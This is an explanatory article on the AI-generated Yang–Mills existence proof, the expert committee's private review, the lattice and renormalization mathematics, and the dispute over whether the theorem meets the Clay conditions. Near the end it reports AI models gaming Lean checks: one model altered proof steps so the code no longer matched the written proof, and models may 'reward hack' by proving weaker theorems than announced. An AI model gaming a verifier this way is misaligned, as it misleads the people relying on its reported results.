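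The committee could have closed much of this gap without releasing any of the manuscript. Once its members had looked at the SU(5) material, they could have said in one sentence that the theory has no Higgs field, and readers would have known that it was not a completion of the Standard Model in the usual sense. The committee did not explain this in its first two statements, and readers could not see it for themselves until 25 November.

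The day after the Lean code came out, Woit argued that OpenAI had given the kind of weak existence proof that the Clay problem excludes. By then the committee had spent about two weeks on the code and had concluded that OpenAI's model had constructed the theory. Whether or not Woit is right, one knowledgeable reader needed only a day to raise a serious question about whether the theorem matched the announcement. The committee had been checking the same question in private.

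### How OpenAI released its other results

OpenAI announced two other results on the same day and made both public. According to ITHome, which was relaying interviews by the American technology site The Verge, OpenAI published the local smoothing proof at once and left researchers to organise themselves to interpret it. For the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it planned to assemble an outside group. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) links to a copy of the disproof in OpenAI's own online repository, although AGMAI had asked for repositories that no AI company controls.

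Only the physics proofs stayed private, and OpenAI and the committee gave slightly different reasons for this. Pearl quotes OpenAI as saying that the physicists had decided to hold the material back and "instead work on writing it up themselves". The committee's first statement, which came within two days, emphasised the risk of error. The two reasons are compatible, but the risk of error justifies withholding the proofs only until they have been checked, while a plan to write them up could justify withholding them for much longer.

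Publishing the local smoothing proof immediately seems to have done no harm. Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, told The Verge that the result looked well founded but that he had not checked the Lean version. Experts often respond to new papers this way, and he was cautious even though the proof was public. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was at least as surprising, since ITHome describes the hypothesis as widely accepted among computer scientists. So the importance of the physics claim can't by itself explain why it was treated differently.

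A better explanation is that the Yang–Mills theorem is harder to state. Experts agree on how to state the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but there was no agreed formal statement of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, so somebody with the right background had to examine OpenAI's version. The committee therefore has a stronger case for an expert check than the shepherds of the other two results had, though this doesn't explain why the check had to be private.

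OpenAI's earlier releases suggest that outsiders are good at finding this kind of problem. The company had announced a solution to another Clay problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published write-up made a narrower claim than the announcement. According to Pearl, people who went through the material became concerned that Lean had verified a weaker statement than the one OpenAI had written down. The Xena blog also used public files to compile its list of mismatches between papers and code in the October collection.

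That collection is also the best evidence for caution. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, says that by 8 October, two days after the release, the public record showed that more than a dozen manuscripts had been revised and three papers had been removed because of a sign error. Public release exposed errors quickly, but it also meant that OpenAI had published them. More than three dozen mathematicians described the release to The Verge in words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal".

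The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A defender of the committee could fairly point out that scientists complained both when OpenAI published everything and when it held something back. But much of the trouble in October came from the number of papers, whereas the physics release was a single manuscript on related theories, and a small group of specialists would have been waiting for it.

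Matt von Hippel, who writes 4 gravitons, partly defended the committee on different grounds, saying that earlier AI-written papers had been hard to read. Others had often made the same complaint, and AGMAI had asked companies to avoid write-ups full of "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology", which it said could make a proof virtually incomprehensible. A 1,147-page proof needs a good explanation, and most physicists would probably rather wait for one than read the original. But they could still have waited if the original had been online, and the few specialists willing to struggle through it could have started.

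### A proof posted in the open

Sussman and Alpöge's work shows how badly the alternative, making unfinished work public, can turn out. They put theirs on GitHub, where anyone could follow it. Their four-dimensional proof is supposed to cover infinite volume, as OpenAI's does, but it is at least 17 times as long as OpenAI's manuscript. Woit praised them for posting their work publicly but called the proof useless in that form.

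Making a proof public therefore isn't enough to get it checked. Somebody has to be willing to do the work, and the committee's members were. They found the weak theorem and the missing credits because they spent weeks on the material. Public posting might not have exposed these problems as quickly.

But they could have done the same work on a public text. The committee has offered to review other people's proofs while leaving the authors free to publish at any time, so it evidently doesn't think a review has to be private. Sussman and Alpöge's approach also let readers know that the four-dimensional proof was unchecked, so they could give it as little weight as they liked.

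Posting work in progress also dates it publicly, which matters in a race between companies. Anyone can see when Sussman and Alpöge posted each piece of their work, but OpenAI's claim to have had a proof on 9 September rests on a timeline that the company published in late October.

### The head start and the outside reconstructions

Pearl quotes OpenAI's admission that choosing the first shepherds shapes who gets involved and "creates asymmetry of information". He compared the plan, if taken to extremes, to the way the warlord in *Mad Max: Fury Road* rations water to his subjects. Many of the researchers who spoke to The Verge were annoyed too. According to ITHome, they wanted the whole community to concentrate on the hard work of verification, and asked why OpenAI was adding a barrier by picking experts itself.

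The committee defended itself by saying that it would later bring in other experts and would claim no credit for the discoveries themselves. This limits the unfairness but doesn't remove it, since the members still had the first chance to understand the proof and find uses for it. Even for a problem that has been open for decades, a month is a long time when AI can do much of the reading, as the response to the Lean code soon showed.

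Within hours of the release on 10 November, outside groups had begun using AI agents to produce documents like the withheld manuscript from the code. Woit linked to two such efforts and concluded that keeping the manuscript secret no longer made sense. He was largely right about pure Yang–Mills theory. The committee had validated the formal theorem, so it had little reason to fear that the result was wrong. Anyone with a capable AI model and the time to use it could work out how the argument went, while everyone else had to rely on other people's reconstructions or wait.

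Continuing to withhold the manuscript may also have made the problem of credit worse. Lean code doesn't need citations to be correct, so an AI agent that reconstructs an argument from code alone has no reliable record of where the ideas came from. Readers who learned the proof from such a reconstruction could easily miss its debt to Balaban and others. The committee could have prevented this by publishing the manuscript alongside its own list of the works OpenAI had failed to credit.

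The manuscript was still useful alongside the reconstructions. An explanation that an AI agent produces in a few hours may be wrong about why a step matters even when the code is right, and readers can compare it with the original. For QCD and the SU(5) theory, the Lean code released on 10 November was no substitute for the manuscript. The arguments for and against withholding the proofs were both strongest for these two theories, because the committee's head start on them lasted until 25 November and the risk of error was greatest there.

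### Who should set the policy

The committee eventually addressed that risk without secrecy, by attaching warnings to the material it released on 25 November. From such a warning, readers learn that the proof may be wrong and that the theorem may not be the one OpenAI announced, and they can also learn whose work is missing from the references. Some people will ignore the warning, but they had already been reading OpenAI's announcement for a month with no warning from the committee attached. The committee could have released the manuscript this way in October and continued its checks.

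Douglas and colleagues wrote that the experience had persuaded them of the value of a check before release. They did not concede that the delay had been a mistake, and they still favoured a short hold in such cases. But they gave up the authority to impose one, arguing that a policy of delay "should not be set by the group that applies it".

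## How does the Yang–Mills proof work?

OpenAI's proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. His bounds for theories on a grid provide much of what is needed to pass from the grid to continuous space, and other mathematicians have explained his method using simpler theories. OpenAI added the step from his bounds to a theory in infinite space. For now, the main sources for that step are the manuscript and the Lean code.

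### The theory on a grid

In Wilson's lattice theory, space and imaginary time form a four-dimensional grid with spacing a. Links join neighbouring grid points, and four links around a small square form a plaquette. Each link has a matrix U from the group SU(N). In the earlier clock analogy, U is the difference between the settings at the two ends of the link. Crossing the link in the opposite direction gives the inverse matrix, U⁻¹.

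To find the field strength, one goes around a plaquette and multiplies the four matrices in order:

U_p = U₁ U₂ U₃⁻¹ U₄⁻¹

If the product is the identity matrix, a clock that travels around the square comes back with the setting it started with, and there is no field there. Any other product means there is a field. Resetting the clock at the starting corner changes U_p to V U_p V⁻¹, where V is the matrix for the change, and resetting the other three clocks leaves U_p alone. The trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is the same for V U_p V⁻¹ as for U_p. Wilson therefore built his action from traces:

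S = β Σ (1 − (1/N) Re Tr U_p)

Here Σ is a sum over all plaquettes, Tr is the trace and Re is the real part. The coupling g sets β = 2N/g², so β is large when the coupling is weak. A plaquette with no field has trace N and adds nothing to the action. For SU(3), each plaquette adds between 0 and 1.5β.

Each configuration of the matrices has weight exp(−S), so strong fields are unlikely when β is large. Averages are calculated by integrating over every possible matrix on every link. The integral is finite because SU(N) is compact, which means its total volume is finite. A grid with 32 points in each direction has about a million points and 4.2 million links. An SU(3) matrix has eight free parameters, so the integral has about 34 million variables.

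When a is small, U_p differs from the identity by about a²F, and the plaquette adds an amount proportional to a⁴F². A unit of volume contains 6/a⁴ plaquettes, so the powers of a cancel and the sum becomes an integral of F². Chatterjee, in *Some progress on 3D Yang–Mills*, writes the components of F as

F_jk = ∂A_k/∂x_j − ∂A_j/∂x_k + [A_j, A_k]

where the bracket means A_jA_k − A_kA_j, the term that vanishes for electromagnetism. He then describes the Yang–Mills measure as the weight exp(−βS) multiplied by a uniform volume on the space of all fields A. He calls this volume hypothetical, and it is the same missing ingredient that makes the path integral undefined. Wilson's version does not need it, because each link has its own well-defined volume.

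### Tuning the coupling

Taking the continuum limit requires adjusting β as the grid spacing a shrinks. Suppose that at some value of β the correlations between measurements fade over ten grid spacings. If the spacing halves and β stays the same, they still fade over ten spacings, which is now half the distance. With repeated halving, the correlations at any fixed distance vanish. If β instead rises too fast as a shrinks, the force disappears at every fixed distance.

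Asymptotic freedom gives the right rate. At one loop, which means including only the first correction from perturbation theory, the rule is

1/g² = (11N/24π²) ln(1/(aΛ))

where Λ is a fixed energy scale and 1/Λ is roughly the distance at which the force becomes strong. The formula is reliable only when a is much smaller than 1/Λ.

For SU(3), the factor 11N/24π² is about 0.139. Halving the lattice spacing a adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the logarithm, so 1/g² rises by 0.0966. Since β = 6/g², each halving raises β by about 0.58. The table starts from β = 6, where g² = 1.

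| Number of halvings | Spacing compared with the start | β | g² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 6.58 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 8.90 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 11.79 | 0.51 |
| 20 | About one millionth | 17.59 | 0.34 |

The coupling goes to zero very slowly, which makes a rigorous proof harder. The errors at each scale are powers of g², and they have to be added up over more and more scales as the grid becomes finer.

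The one-loop rule is also not accurate enough for the continuum limit. The next correction to 1/g² is tiny compared with the main term, but it grows without bound, like the logarithm of ln(1/(aΛ)). Tuning β by the one-loop rule alone would make the masses in the theory keep rising slowly as a goes to 0. A construction therefore needs a more precise value of the coupling than the table gives.

Solving the formula for aΛ gives aΛ = exp(−24π²/(11Ng²)). A mass measured in grid units should be proportional to aΛ, apart from the same slowly varying correction. This is the exp(−1/g²) dependence described earlier, so perturbation theory can predict how to tune the coupling but not the masses themselves.

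The theory is much easier to handle when β is small. Michael Douglas, a member of the committee, has a Lean project called *lgt* with a complete proof of a mass gap for lattice theories with the group U(n). The proof was finished in May 2026 and uses a method due to Roland Dobrushin, which works when each link only weakly influences its neighbours. For three-by-three matrices, the theorem requires β to be below 0.01. The continuum limit takes β to infinity, so this result doesn't help with it directly.

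### Balaban's method, one scale at a time

On a fine grid, the field fluctuates at every distance from the grid spacing a up to the size of the box. Balaban dealt with these fluctuations in stages, starting with the shortest. The clearest introduction to his method is a series by the mathematician Jonathan Dimock that begins with *The Renormalization Group According to Balaban I* (2011). The series explains the method for the φ⁴ theory in three dimensions. Gauge fields add further complications.

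**Block averaging** divides the grid into blocks with L points along each side and averages the field over each block. Integrating over all the fine fields that have the same block averages then gives a new weight for fields on a grid that is L times coarser. The total integral over all fields, which physicists call the partition function, stays the same. *The Renormalization Group According to Balaban III* (2013) repeats this step until the fine grid has become a coarse one. With L = 2, ten steps would turn a spacing of 1/1,024 into 1, although the theorems need a larger L.

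A calculation with only two grid points shows what a step does. Let the field values be m + d and m − d, so that m is their average. If the interaction is λφ⁴ at each point, the total is

λ(m + d)⁴ + λ(m − d)⁴ = 2λm⁴ + 12λm²d² + 2λd⁴

If the average of d² is σ², integrating over d leaves, to a first approximation, 2λm⁴ + 12λσ²m² plus a constant. The m² term acts like a mass for the field, although the original interaction contained no such term. The action after a step is called the effective action, and it contains everything the short fluctuations contribute to the physics at longer distances.

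Physicists add terms called counterterms to the original action to cancel these contributions. Dimock needs one for the constant and another for the mass. In three dimensions, each step multiplies the mass term by L², so with L = 2 an initial error grows about a million times larger in ten steps. Dimock treats the steps as a dynamical system, in which each state determines the next, and proves that some starting value leads to the desired end. He does this instead of calculating the counterterms as a perturbation series.

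Pure Yang–Mills theory is easier in this one respect, because gauge symmetry forbids a mass term, so the main quantity to tune is the coupling. Each step follows the table above in reverse, lowering β by about 0.58 for SU(3) and L = 2.

**Averaging a gauge field.** The average of two matrices in SU(N) is usually not in SU(N). Similarly, in a plane, the average of a turn by 0° and a turn by 180° is the zero matrix, which isn't a turn. Links at different places also have different clock settings, so one has to carry their matrices to a common point before comparing them. *Stability for QED in d=3* (2022) cites a paper by Balaban devoted to averaging operators for lattice gauge theories.

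**Expanding around the lowest-action field.** For any coarse field, there is a fine field that has the lowest action of all those with the right block averages. Balaban used this minimiser as a background and treated the rest of the fine field as a fluctuation around it. In Dimock's version, *The Renormalization Group According to Balaban II* (2012), this expansion produces a new action and a separate integral over the fluctuations.

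This is useful because a fluctuation that leaves all the block averages unchanged can't extend smoothly over many blocks, so its correlations die off exponentially over a few blocks, even in a theory whose classical waves have no mass. The integral then nearly splits into independent pieces, and mathematicians can write it as a cluster expansion, which is a convergent sum over small groups of blocks. Balaban needed separate papers on the minimiser and on how fluctuations spread through a background gauge field.

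**Small and large fields.** An expansion in the coupling works only where the field is not too large, so after each step Balaban divided the grid into small-field regions, which he analysed in detail, and large-field regions, which he bounded only crudely. For a gauge field, the natural measure of size is how far U_p is from the identity, because the matrix on a single link depends on the clock settings.

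Crude bounds are enough because large fields are very unlikely. In Dimock's φ⁴ theory, the limit on a small field is a power of −ln λ, where λ is the strength of the interaction. If λ is 0.001 and the power is 1, the limit is 6.9. A bell curve with standard deviation 1 falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of its peak height at that distance from its centre. Large-field regions could occur in a great many places, but each additional block brings another small factor, so the sum over all of them stays small. In Wilson's theory, the action similarly penalises a plaquette far from the identity, and the penalty grows with β.

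At the end, Dimock obtains upper and lower bounds on the partition function that don't depend on the original grid spacing. Their logarithms are proportional to the volume of the box. This property, called ultraviolet stability, rules out failures at short distances, such as an energy per unit volume that becomes infinite despite the counterterms.

According to the page *Tadeusz Bałaban* on nLab, an online reference work for mathematics and physics, Balaban proved ultraviolet stability for Yang–Mills theory in three dimensions, and for small fields in four dimensions. The first of his main four-dimensional papers, from 1987, derives the effective actions and the change in the coupling. The second, from 1988, covers the cluster expansions. His later papers dealt with large fields.

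### What Balaban left undone

A bound does not show that a limit exists, because a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 can fluctuate forever without converging. Balaban's bounds also mainly concerned the partition function and the effective action, whereas a quantum theory requires correlations between measurable quantities.

The coarse fields make this second problem worse. A block average depends on many arbitrary choices, such as the paths used to carry the matrices. Physicists want to know the correlations of quantities such as the trace of F², which don't depend on these choices.

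The steps must also stop before the blocks reach the size 1/Λ, because the coupling grows with every step. In the example above, ten steps bring β from 11.79 down to 6. The one-loop formula would give about 0.2 after another ten, but it stops being reliable long before that. The method then leaves a theory on a coarse grid with a strong coupling, which the expansion can no longer control. This doesn't matter in a very small box, because the steps reach the size of the box first, but in infinite space there are always longer distances to deal with.

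According to the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik (*Twórcy AI zainspirowani pracami polskiego matematyka*, 2026), Balaban overcame some of the difficulties but found the remaining work exceptionally laborious. This is plausible because Dimock needed three papers to explain the method for a theory with one field, no gauge symmetry and one dimension fewer.

### How OpenAI's proof reaches infinite space

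The committee's first statement credited OpenAI with following the theory to infinite distances and proving that it has a proper continuum limit. After the Lean code came out, Woit described the result as existence by compactness, which means getting a limit from a bounded sequence without showing that the whole sequence converges. For example, the sequence 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and so on has no limit, but taking every second number gives a sequence that converges to 0.3 or 0.7, depending on where one starts.

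On a grid with fixed spacing, a standard compactness argument easily gives a theory on the infinite grid. It starts with a list of local quantities that together determine the theory, such as traces and products of traces around closed loops of links. With each trace divided by N, every quantity has an average between −1 and 1 in every box, however large. The first average therefore converges along some sequence of growing boxes, the second also converges along some subsequence of those boxes, and so on. Taking the first box from the first sequence, the second from the second, and so on gives a single sequence along which all the averages converge.

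This argument works at any coupling, so it avoids the problem that the force is strong at long distances. It also answers Woit's question from October about what it could mean to have an infinite-volume limit without knowing enough about it to say whether there is a mass gap. A gap would help the averages converge as the box grows. Compactness gives a limit even if the averages don't converge, but there may then be several limits. At very small β, Dobrushin's method shows that there is only one.

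Removing the grid is much harder, because the interesting quantities no longer stay between −1 and 1. In the continuum, the quantity of interest is F, which is roughly the distance of U_p from the identity divided by a². For SU(3) at weak coupling, the average of 1 − (1/3) Re Tr U_p is about 2/β. If we start at β = 6 and ten times halve the grid spacing a, this average roughly halves, but a⁴ shrinks by a factor of about a trillion. The average of F² at a single point therefore grows by a factor of about 500 billion.

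The field at a single point therefore has no sensible limit, as is usual in quantum field theory. One has to average the field over a region of fixed size, subtract the infinite parts, and show that what is left stays bounded as the grid becomes finer. To extend the result to infinite space, one also needs bounds that don't get worse as the box grows. With such bounds, one can choose a subsequence as before. Methods like Balaban's are a natural way to get these bounds, because they track the field at every distance from the grid spacing up to some fixed small length.

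The committee's second and fourth statements and Woit's posts don't explain how OpenAI's models got bounds that hold in boxes of every size. One standard tool is the chessboard estimate, which relies on reflection positivity. It bounds the probability of an unusual event in one cell of the box using the probability that the same event, or its mirror image, happens in every cell. This comparison involves only the partition function per cell, so the bound doesn't depend on the size of the box. The estimate would combine well with Balaban's bounds, which are proportional to the volume, but OpenAI's models may have used another method.

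The limit of a subsequence of lattice theories keeps some of their properties, including reflection positivity, as explained earlier. It does not automatically have full rotational symmetry, because a grid looks the same only after turns of 90°. The limit could also be trivial, with no interactions, unless the proof controls what happens at short distances. Woit argues that OpenAI did not establish enough about the limit to meet the Clay conditions. He does not specify in his posts whether the proof needs a subsequence for the grid spacing, the size of the box or both.

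The Clay problem asks for a proof for all compact simple groups, but neither OpenAI's announcement, as Woit quotes it, nor the committee's second and fourth statements specify which groups the pure Yang–Mills theorem covers. Nothing in the general approach favours one group over another, since each has a Wilson action and gives an asymptotically free theory, with a different number in place of N in the formula for the coupling. The manuscript's versions with matter particles use SU(3) and SU(5).

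Woit thinks the subject needs new ideas and sees few in the material. Compactness is an old technique, and Balaban's method is forty years old, but nobody had combined them in this way in four dimensions. Jaffe and Witten had written that no existing method suggested how to reach infinite volume. Carrying out a known strategy this difficult can be a major achievement, even if it teaches physicists little about why the strong force behaves as it does.

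### Which steps people have checked

Specialists have studied Balaban's method for decades, and the compactness argument on a fixed grid is standard. The bounds that connect the two are less well understood. A computer has checked that they imply the formal theorem, but Antipov reported on 12 November that nobody could yet fully make sense of the proof. Woit says that in assessing the pure Yang–Mills material, the committee mainly checked that the Lean version agrees with the claims in ordinary language. Such a check can show what the proof establishes without explaining why it works.

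The Lean proof also doesn't guarantee every step of the 1,147-page manuscript. As Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, the usual test of an AI model's translation of a written proof into Lean is whether Lean accepts it. The model can pass this test by changing the argument, for example by replacing a faulty step with a correct one. The theorem is then true, but the written proof is still wrong. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof.

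Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will ever stop. No computer can solve the halting problem in every case. Their result is about all possible mathematical texts, so experts can still compare a particular manuscript with a particular piece of code. Douglas and colleagues included this comparison in their plans on 3 November, when they said they were checking that the formalisation "aligns with the informal treatment".

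The final theorem on pure Yang–Mills theory is much more reliable than any single explanation in the manuscript's proof. To confirm the manuscript's reason for a bound, a reader has to check the matching part of the code or work through the argument by hand. The arguments for the theories with quarks and for SU(5) are even less reliable, because the committee released them with a warning that it had not yet assessed them.

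### Who deserves credit

Douglas and colleagues criticised OpenAI's manuscript for not properly crediting earlier work, but they did not list the works they had in mind. Of the earlier work, the committee's first statement had named only Balaban's ideas, which it described as among the important elements of the proof. Nasz Dziennik calls his methods the basis of two AI-assisted attempts on the problem.

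Balaban's programme was spread over many papers, and others developed parts of it, so his name alone would not show which earlier work, if any, OpenAI's manuscript depends on. The references in *Stability for QED in d=3* include nine of his papers on lattice gauge theory, as well as work by Jaffe and co-authors on the Higgs model, by Schor and co-authors on matter particles, and by Dimock and John Imbrie. Someone who has read both the manuscript and the earlier work would have to judge whether it depends on any particular one of these. Jaffe is well placed to help, but he contributed to this literature and so has a personal interest in how the credit is shared.

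The Lean version makes it harder to see how much the proof draws on Balaban's work, because a Lean proof can't use a published paper as justification. Where an ordinary paper would cite Balaban for a bound, the code has to prove the bound or replace it with something else. One advantage is that any mistakes in his papers would not affect the theorem.

A separate question is how much of the work is the model's own. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), which treats a related theory in two dimensions, documents this precisely for its own results. According to the paper, work began in April 2025, and the main ideas were in place by February 2026 and were presented that March and April at MPI Leipzig, Stanford University and a Simons Collaboration Meeting. The paper then lists the seven lemmas and propositions that OpenAI's models helped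 to prove. A similar list for OpenAI's manuscript would identify which bounds come from Balaban, which from later authors and which the model found itself.

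## Does the Yang–Mills theorem establish what OpenAI announced?

OpenAI's models have proved a theorem about pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions, and the committee accepts that the theory they constructed is the right one. It is less clear that the theorem settles the existence part of the Clay problem, as OpenAI implied it does. Jaffe and Witten excluded one kind of existence proof from the prize, and Woit thinks OpenAI's proof is of that kind.

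### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns the force field alone, without quarks. According to Antipov, who reported on the committee's assessment, the construction goes all the way from the grid to continuous space-time. It also covers infinite space.

The theorem does not establish a mass gap or, as Antipov reports, a unique limit as space becomes infinite, though a reader of the announcement might have expected both. Without a unique limit, different sequences of ever larger boxes could in principle lead to different theories. Antipov mentions this problem only for the size of the box. The limit of zero grid spacing may be better established, since the committee's first statement, which Woit quotes, called it a "proper continuum limit".

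In a later article, Antipov writes that the committee pointed out several unresolved questions when it approved the construction.

### Why OpenAI's first test was too weak

A correct theorem on this subject could still prove too little. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first too weak to show that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the construction passed. Douglas and colleagues did not describe these tests in their fourth statement.

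A theorem that some quantum field theory in four dimensions satisfies the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms is useful only if it connects that theory with Yang–Mills theory in particular, because a field with no interactions also satisfies the axioms.

The theorem could connect its theory to Yang–Mills by requiring it to be a limit of Yang–Mills theories on a grid, but this isn't enough if the theorem allows any choice of the lattice coupling β. If β stays fixed as the grid becomes finer, correlations at any given distance vanish, so in the limit the field at one point is unrelated to the field at any other. For example, if correlations shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) every ten grid spacings, two points a distance 1 apart on a grid with spacing 1/1,024 have a correlation of about exp(−102), or 10⁻⁴⁴.

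This limit is useless as physics, but it passes several tests. It satisfies reflection positivity, and its only quantum state is the vacuum. It also has a mass gap in a trivial sense, because there are no other states that could have energy close to zero. Jaffe and Witten rule out such cases by asking for a non-trivial theory.

If β instead rises too fast, the force vanishes at every distance. For SU(3), the result is eight fields that resemble electromagnetism and don't interact with one another. The theory now has particles, and its waves travel at the speed of light, but it isn't Yang–Mills theory, in which gluons interact with each other.

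A stronger test would be to check how the force changes with distance. Jaffe and Witten require the theory to agree with asymptotic freedom at short distances. To first approximation, the coupling at a distance r in the SU(3) theory satisfies 1/g² = 0.139 ln(1/(rΛ)), where 1/Λ is again roughly the distance at which the force becomes strong.

| Distance r, as a fraction of 1/Λ | g² in Yang–Mills theory | g² in a theory without interactions |
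|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1.56 | 0 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.04 | 0 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.78 | 0 |

A theorem that established the middle column with error bounds would rule out both false limits above. It would also be much harder to prove than the existence of some limit. The strength of the committee's tests depends partly on whether they include a condition like this.

A construction can have properties that the theorem about it leaves out, so the same construction could fail to support OpenAI's claim at first and then pass the stronger tests. For example, someone might prove that there is a prime number above 100 by producing 101. The theorem does not imply that any prime lies between 100 and 110, but this is easy to prove using 101. The committee could similarly ask for further properties of the theory that OpenAI's models had constructed. Douglas and colleagues don't explain whether the original code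 already implied these properties or somebody had to write further proofs.

Xena mentions a common worry that AI models writing Lean code will "reward hack", or satisfy the checker without doing the intended job. Proving a weak theorem is one natural way to do this. The committee found a milder problem, because the construction was better than the theorem first offered as evidence for it. This finding is good evidence that OpenAI's models did not simply construct a trivial theory and call it Yang–Mills. It is weaker evidence that the theory has every property physicists want, because a test can only confirm the properties it checks.

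The committee later assessed supplementary material on pure Yang–Mills theory, again mainly by comparing the Lean version with the claims in ordinary language. This didn't change Woit's view. He wrote in his post about it that claims to have solved half of the Millennium problem were "simply untrue".

### What the Clay problem excludes

Woit's argument depends on a sentence on page 12 of Jaffe and Witten's official description of the problem. As Woit quotes it, they "specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness) as the solution to the existence part" unless the proof also uses other methods to show that the limit has further properties, "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms".

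A compactness argument shows that some subsequence converges, but not what it converges to or whether another subsequence would give a different answer.

The Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet, is a physical example. Each point of a grid has a spin that points up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to point the same way. In two dimensions the model is magnetic below a temperature of about 2.27 in its natural units. At a temperature of 2, the average spin in the middle of a very large box is +0.91 if all the spins on the edge point up, and −0.91 if they all point down. A sequence of growing boxes therefore has no single limit if the edge spins switch between all up and all down from one box to the next, although it does have a limit if they always point up or always point down.

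A continuum limit can also exist but be the wrong theory, as with φ⁴ theory in four dimensions. One can put the theory on a grid, with an interaction at every point, and use compactness to get a continuum limit. When Jaffe and Witten wrote their description, physicists already suspected that the interaction would disappear in the limit. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved this in 2021 by showing that every continuum limit of the standard lattice version is Gaussian, which means that the correlations between pairs of points determine all the others, as they do for a field without interactions.

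A Gaussian random number, meaning one that follows a bell curve, has an average fourth power of 3 if its average is zero and its average square is 1. A fair coin that gives +1 or −1 has the same average and average square, but its average fourth power is 1, and the difference of −2 shows that it isn't Gaussian. For a field, mathematicians compare the correlations among four points with the value calculated from pairs of points alone, and the difference measures the interaction. Aizenman and Duminil-Copin showed that in four dimensions this difference, suitably scaled, goes to zero as the grid becomes finer.

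A theorem that four-dimensional φ⁴ lattice theories have a continuum limit would therefore be true, and a computer could check its proof. But the title "existence of φ⁴ theory" would mislead readers who expected an interacting theory.

An important existence proof can still fall short of what a Clay prize requires, as happened with the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. In 1934 Jean Leray used compactness to prove that these equations have solutions in a weak sense, and mathematicians have built on his theorem ever since. Nobody treated it as a solution of the Clay problem, which asks whether smooth solutions always exist.

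### Does the exclusion apply?

Woit argues that OpenAI produced "exactly this sort of" existence proof and did not separately establish the mass gap or comparable properties. He therefore calls OpenAI's claim about the Clay problem extremely misleading.

OpenAI's wording was more careful than many accounts of it. The company described the existence of the pure theory as part of the Clay problem, which it is. But most readers would conclude, as journalists did, that OpenAI had solved that part. Lausson (2026), in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*, reported the next day that OpenAI said it had solved the first part of a million-dollar problem. He also noted that an author of the official description was on the committee, which made the claim sound more authoritative.

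Whether the exclusion applies depends on how one reads the exception. On a strict reading, a proof by compactness must show both that the theory satisfies the axioms and that it has a mass gap. OpenAI's result would then clearly fail, but so would any compactness proof that did not solve the whole Clay problem. On a looser reading, "such as" introduces examples, and proving the axioms would be enough. The looser reading fits the rest of the description better, since Jaffe and Witten define existence by axioms and ask for the gap as a further property.

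On the looser reading, the missing gap isn't enough to make Woit's case. He would also have to show that the theorem leaves out a required axiom or fails to identify the theory, and his posts don't go through the axioms one by one. The committee's tests also count against his case, because they concern properties of the limit, and a compactness argument alone would not have passed a test that distinguishes Yang–Mills theory from a theory without interactions.

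The committee has not answered Woit directly. Antipov reports that the committee thought OpenAI's model had solved the existence part and left the mass gap open, but it reached this view before Woit published his objection. Two weeks after the objection, Douglas and colleagues still called the result a proof of "the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory" in the title of their fourth statement. They did not mention the Clay problem or the exclusion.

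Jaffe signed that statement, so he evidently thinks the word "existence" is fair. Either he or Witten could settle much of this dispute by briefly explaining what they meant by their exception. Woit's later posts record no reply from OpenAI or the Clay Institute. The institute is unlikely to rule soon, because its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years before it considers a prize.

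The blog 4 gravitons anticipated this kind of argument on 6 November, five days before Woit raised his objection. It said that, from the outside, the field had seemed like "a zoo of different assumptions and objections", in which one person might be convinced of having solved the problem while another found the solution totally unsatisfactory.

### Which properties the limit has

The dispute is about what OpenAI's models proved about the limit. The committee's second and fourth statements don't list the axioms, but some of the axioms follow from the method.

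| Property | What it rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Continuum limit | A theory that exists only on a grid | Proved, possibly only for a subsequence |
| Infinite space | A theory that exists only in a box | Proved, without uniqueness |
| Identity as Yang–Mills theory | A trivial or different theory | Passed the committee's tests |
| Reflection positivity | Negative probabilities | Follows if the lattice theories are Wilson's |
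| Symmetry under all rotations | A conflict with special relativity | Does not follow from compactness |
| A single vacuum | A mixture of several theories | Does not follow from compactness |
| Mass gap | Particles with no mass | Not proved |
| Confinement | Free quarks | Not proved, and not part of the Clay problem |

The two axioms that don't follow from compactness need the most careful checking. OpenAI's models may have proved them by other means, which would make Woit's objection much weaker.

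Symmetry under rotations is harder to get from a grid than symmetry under shifts. A grid looks the same after a shift by one spacing, and these shifts become as small as one likes as the spacing shrinks, so symmetry under all shifts is fairly easy to get in the limit. But even a very fine grid allows only turns of 90°.

Full rotational symmetry matters because imaginary time is one of the four directions. When mathematicians return to real time, rotations between time and space become changes between observers moving at different speeds. A limit without full rotational symmetry could describe a world where the laws of physics depend on the observer's speed.

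Physicists have good reasons to expect that the symmetry comes back. For a free wave with wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength, the grid replaces k² with approximately

k² − (a²/12)(k₁⁴ + k₂⁴ + k₃⁴ + k₄⁴)

where k₁ to k₄ are the components of the wave along the four axes. When ak = 0.5, the error is about 2.1% for a wave along one axis and 0.5% for a wave along the diagonal. On a grid ten times finer, the same errors are about 0.02% and 0.005%, so the difference between the directions quickly disappears.

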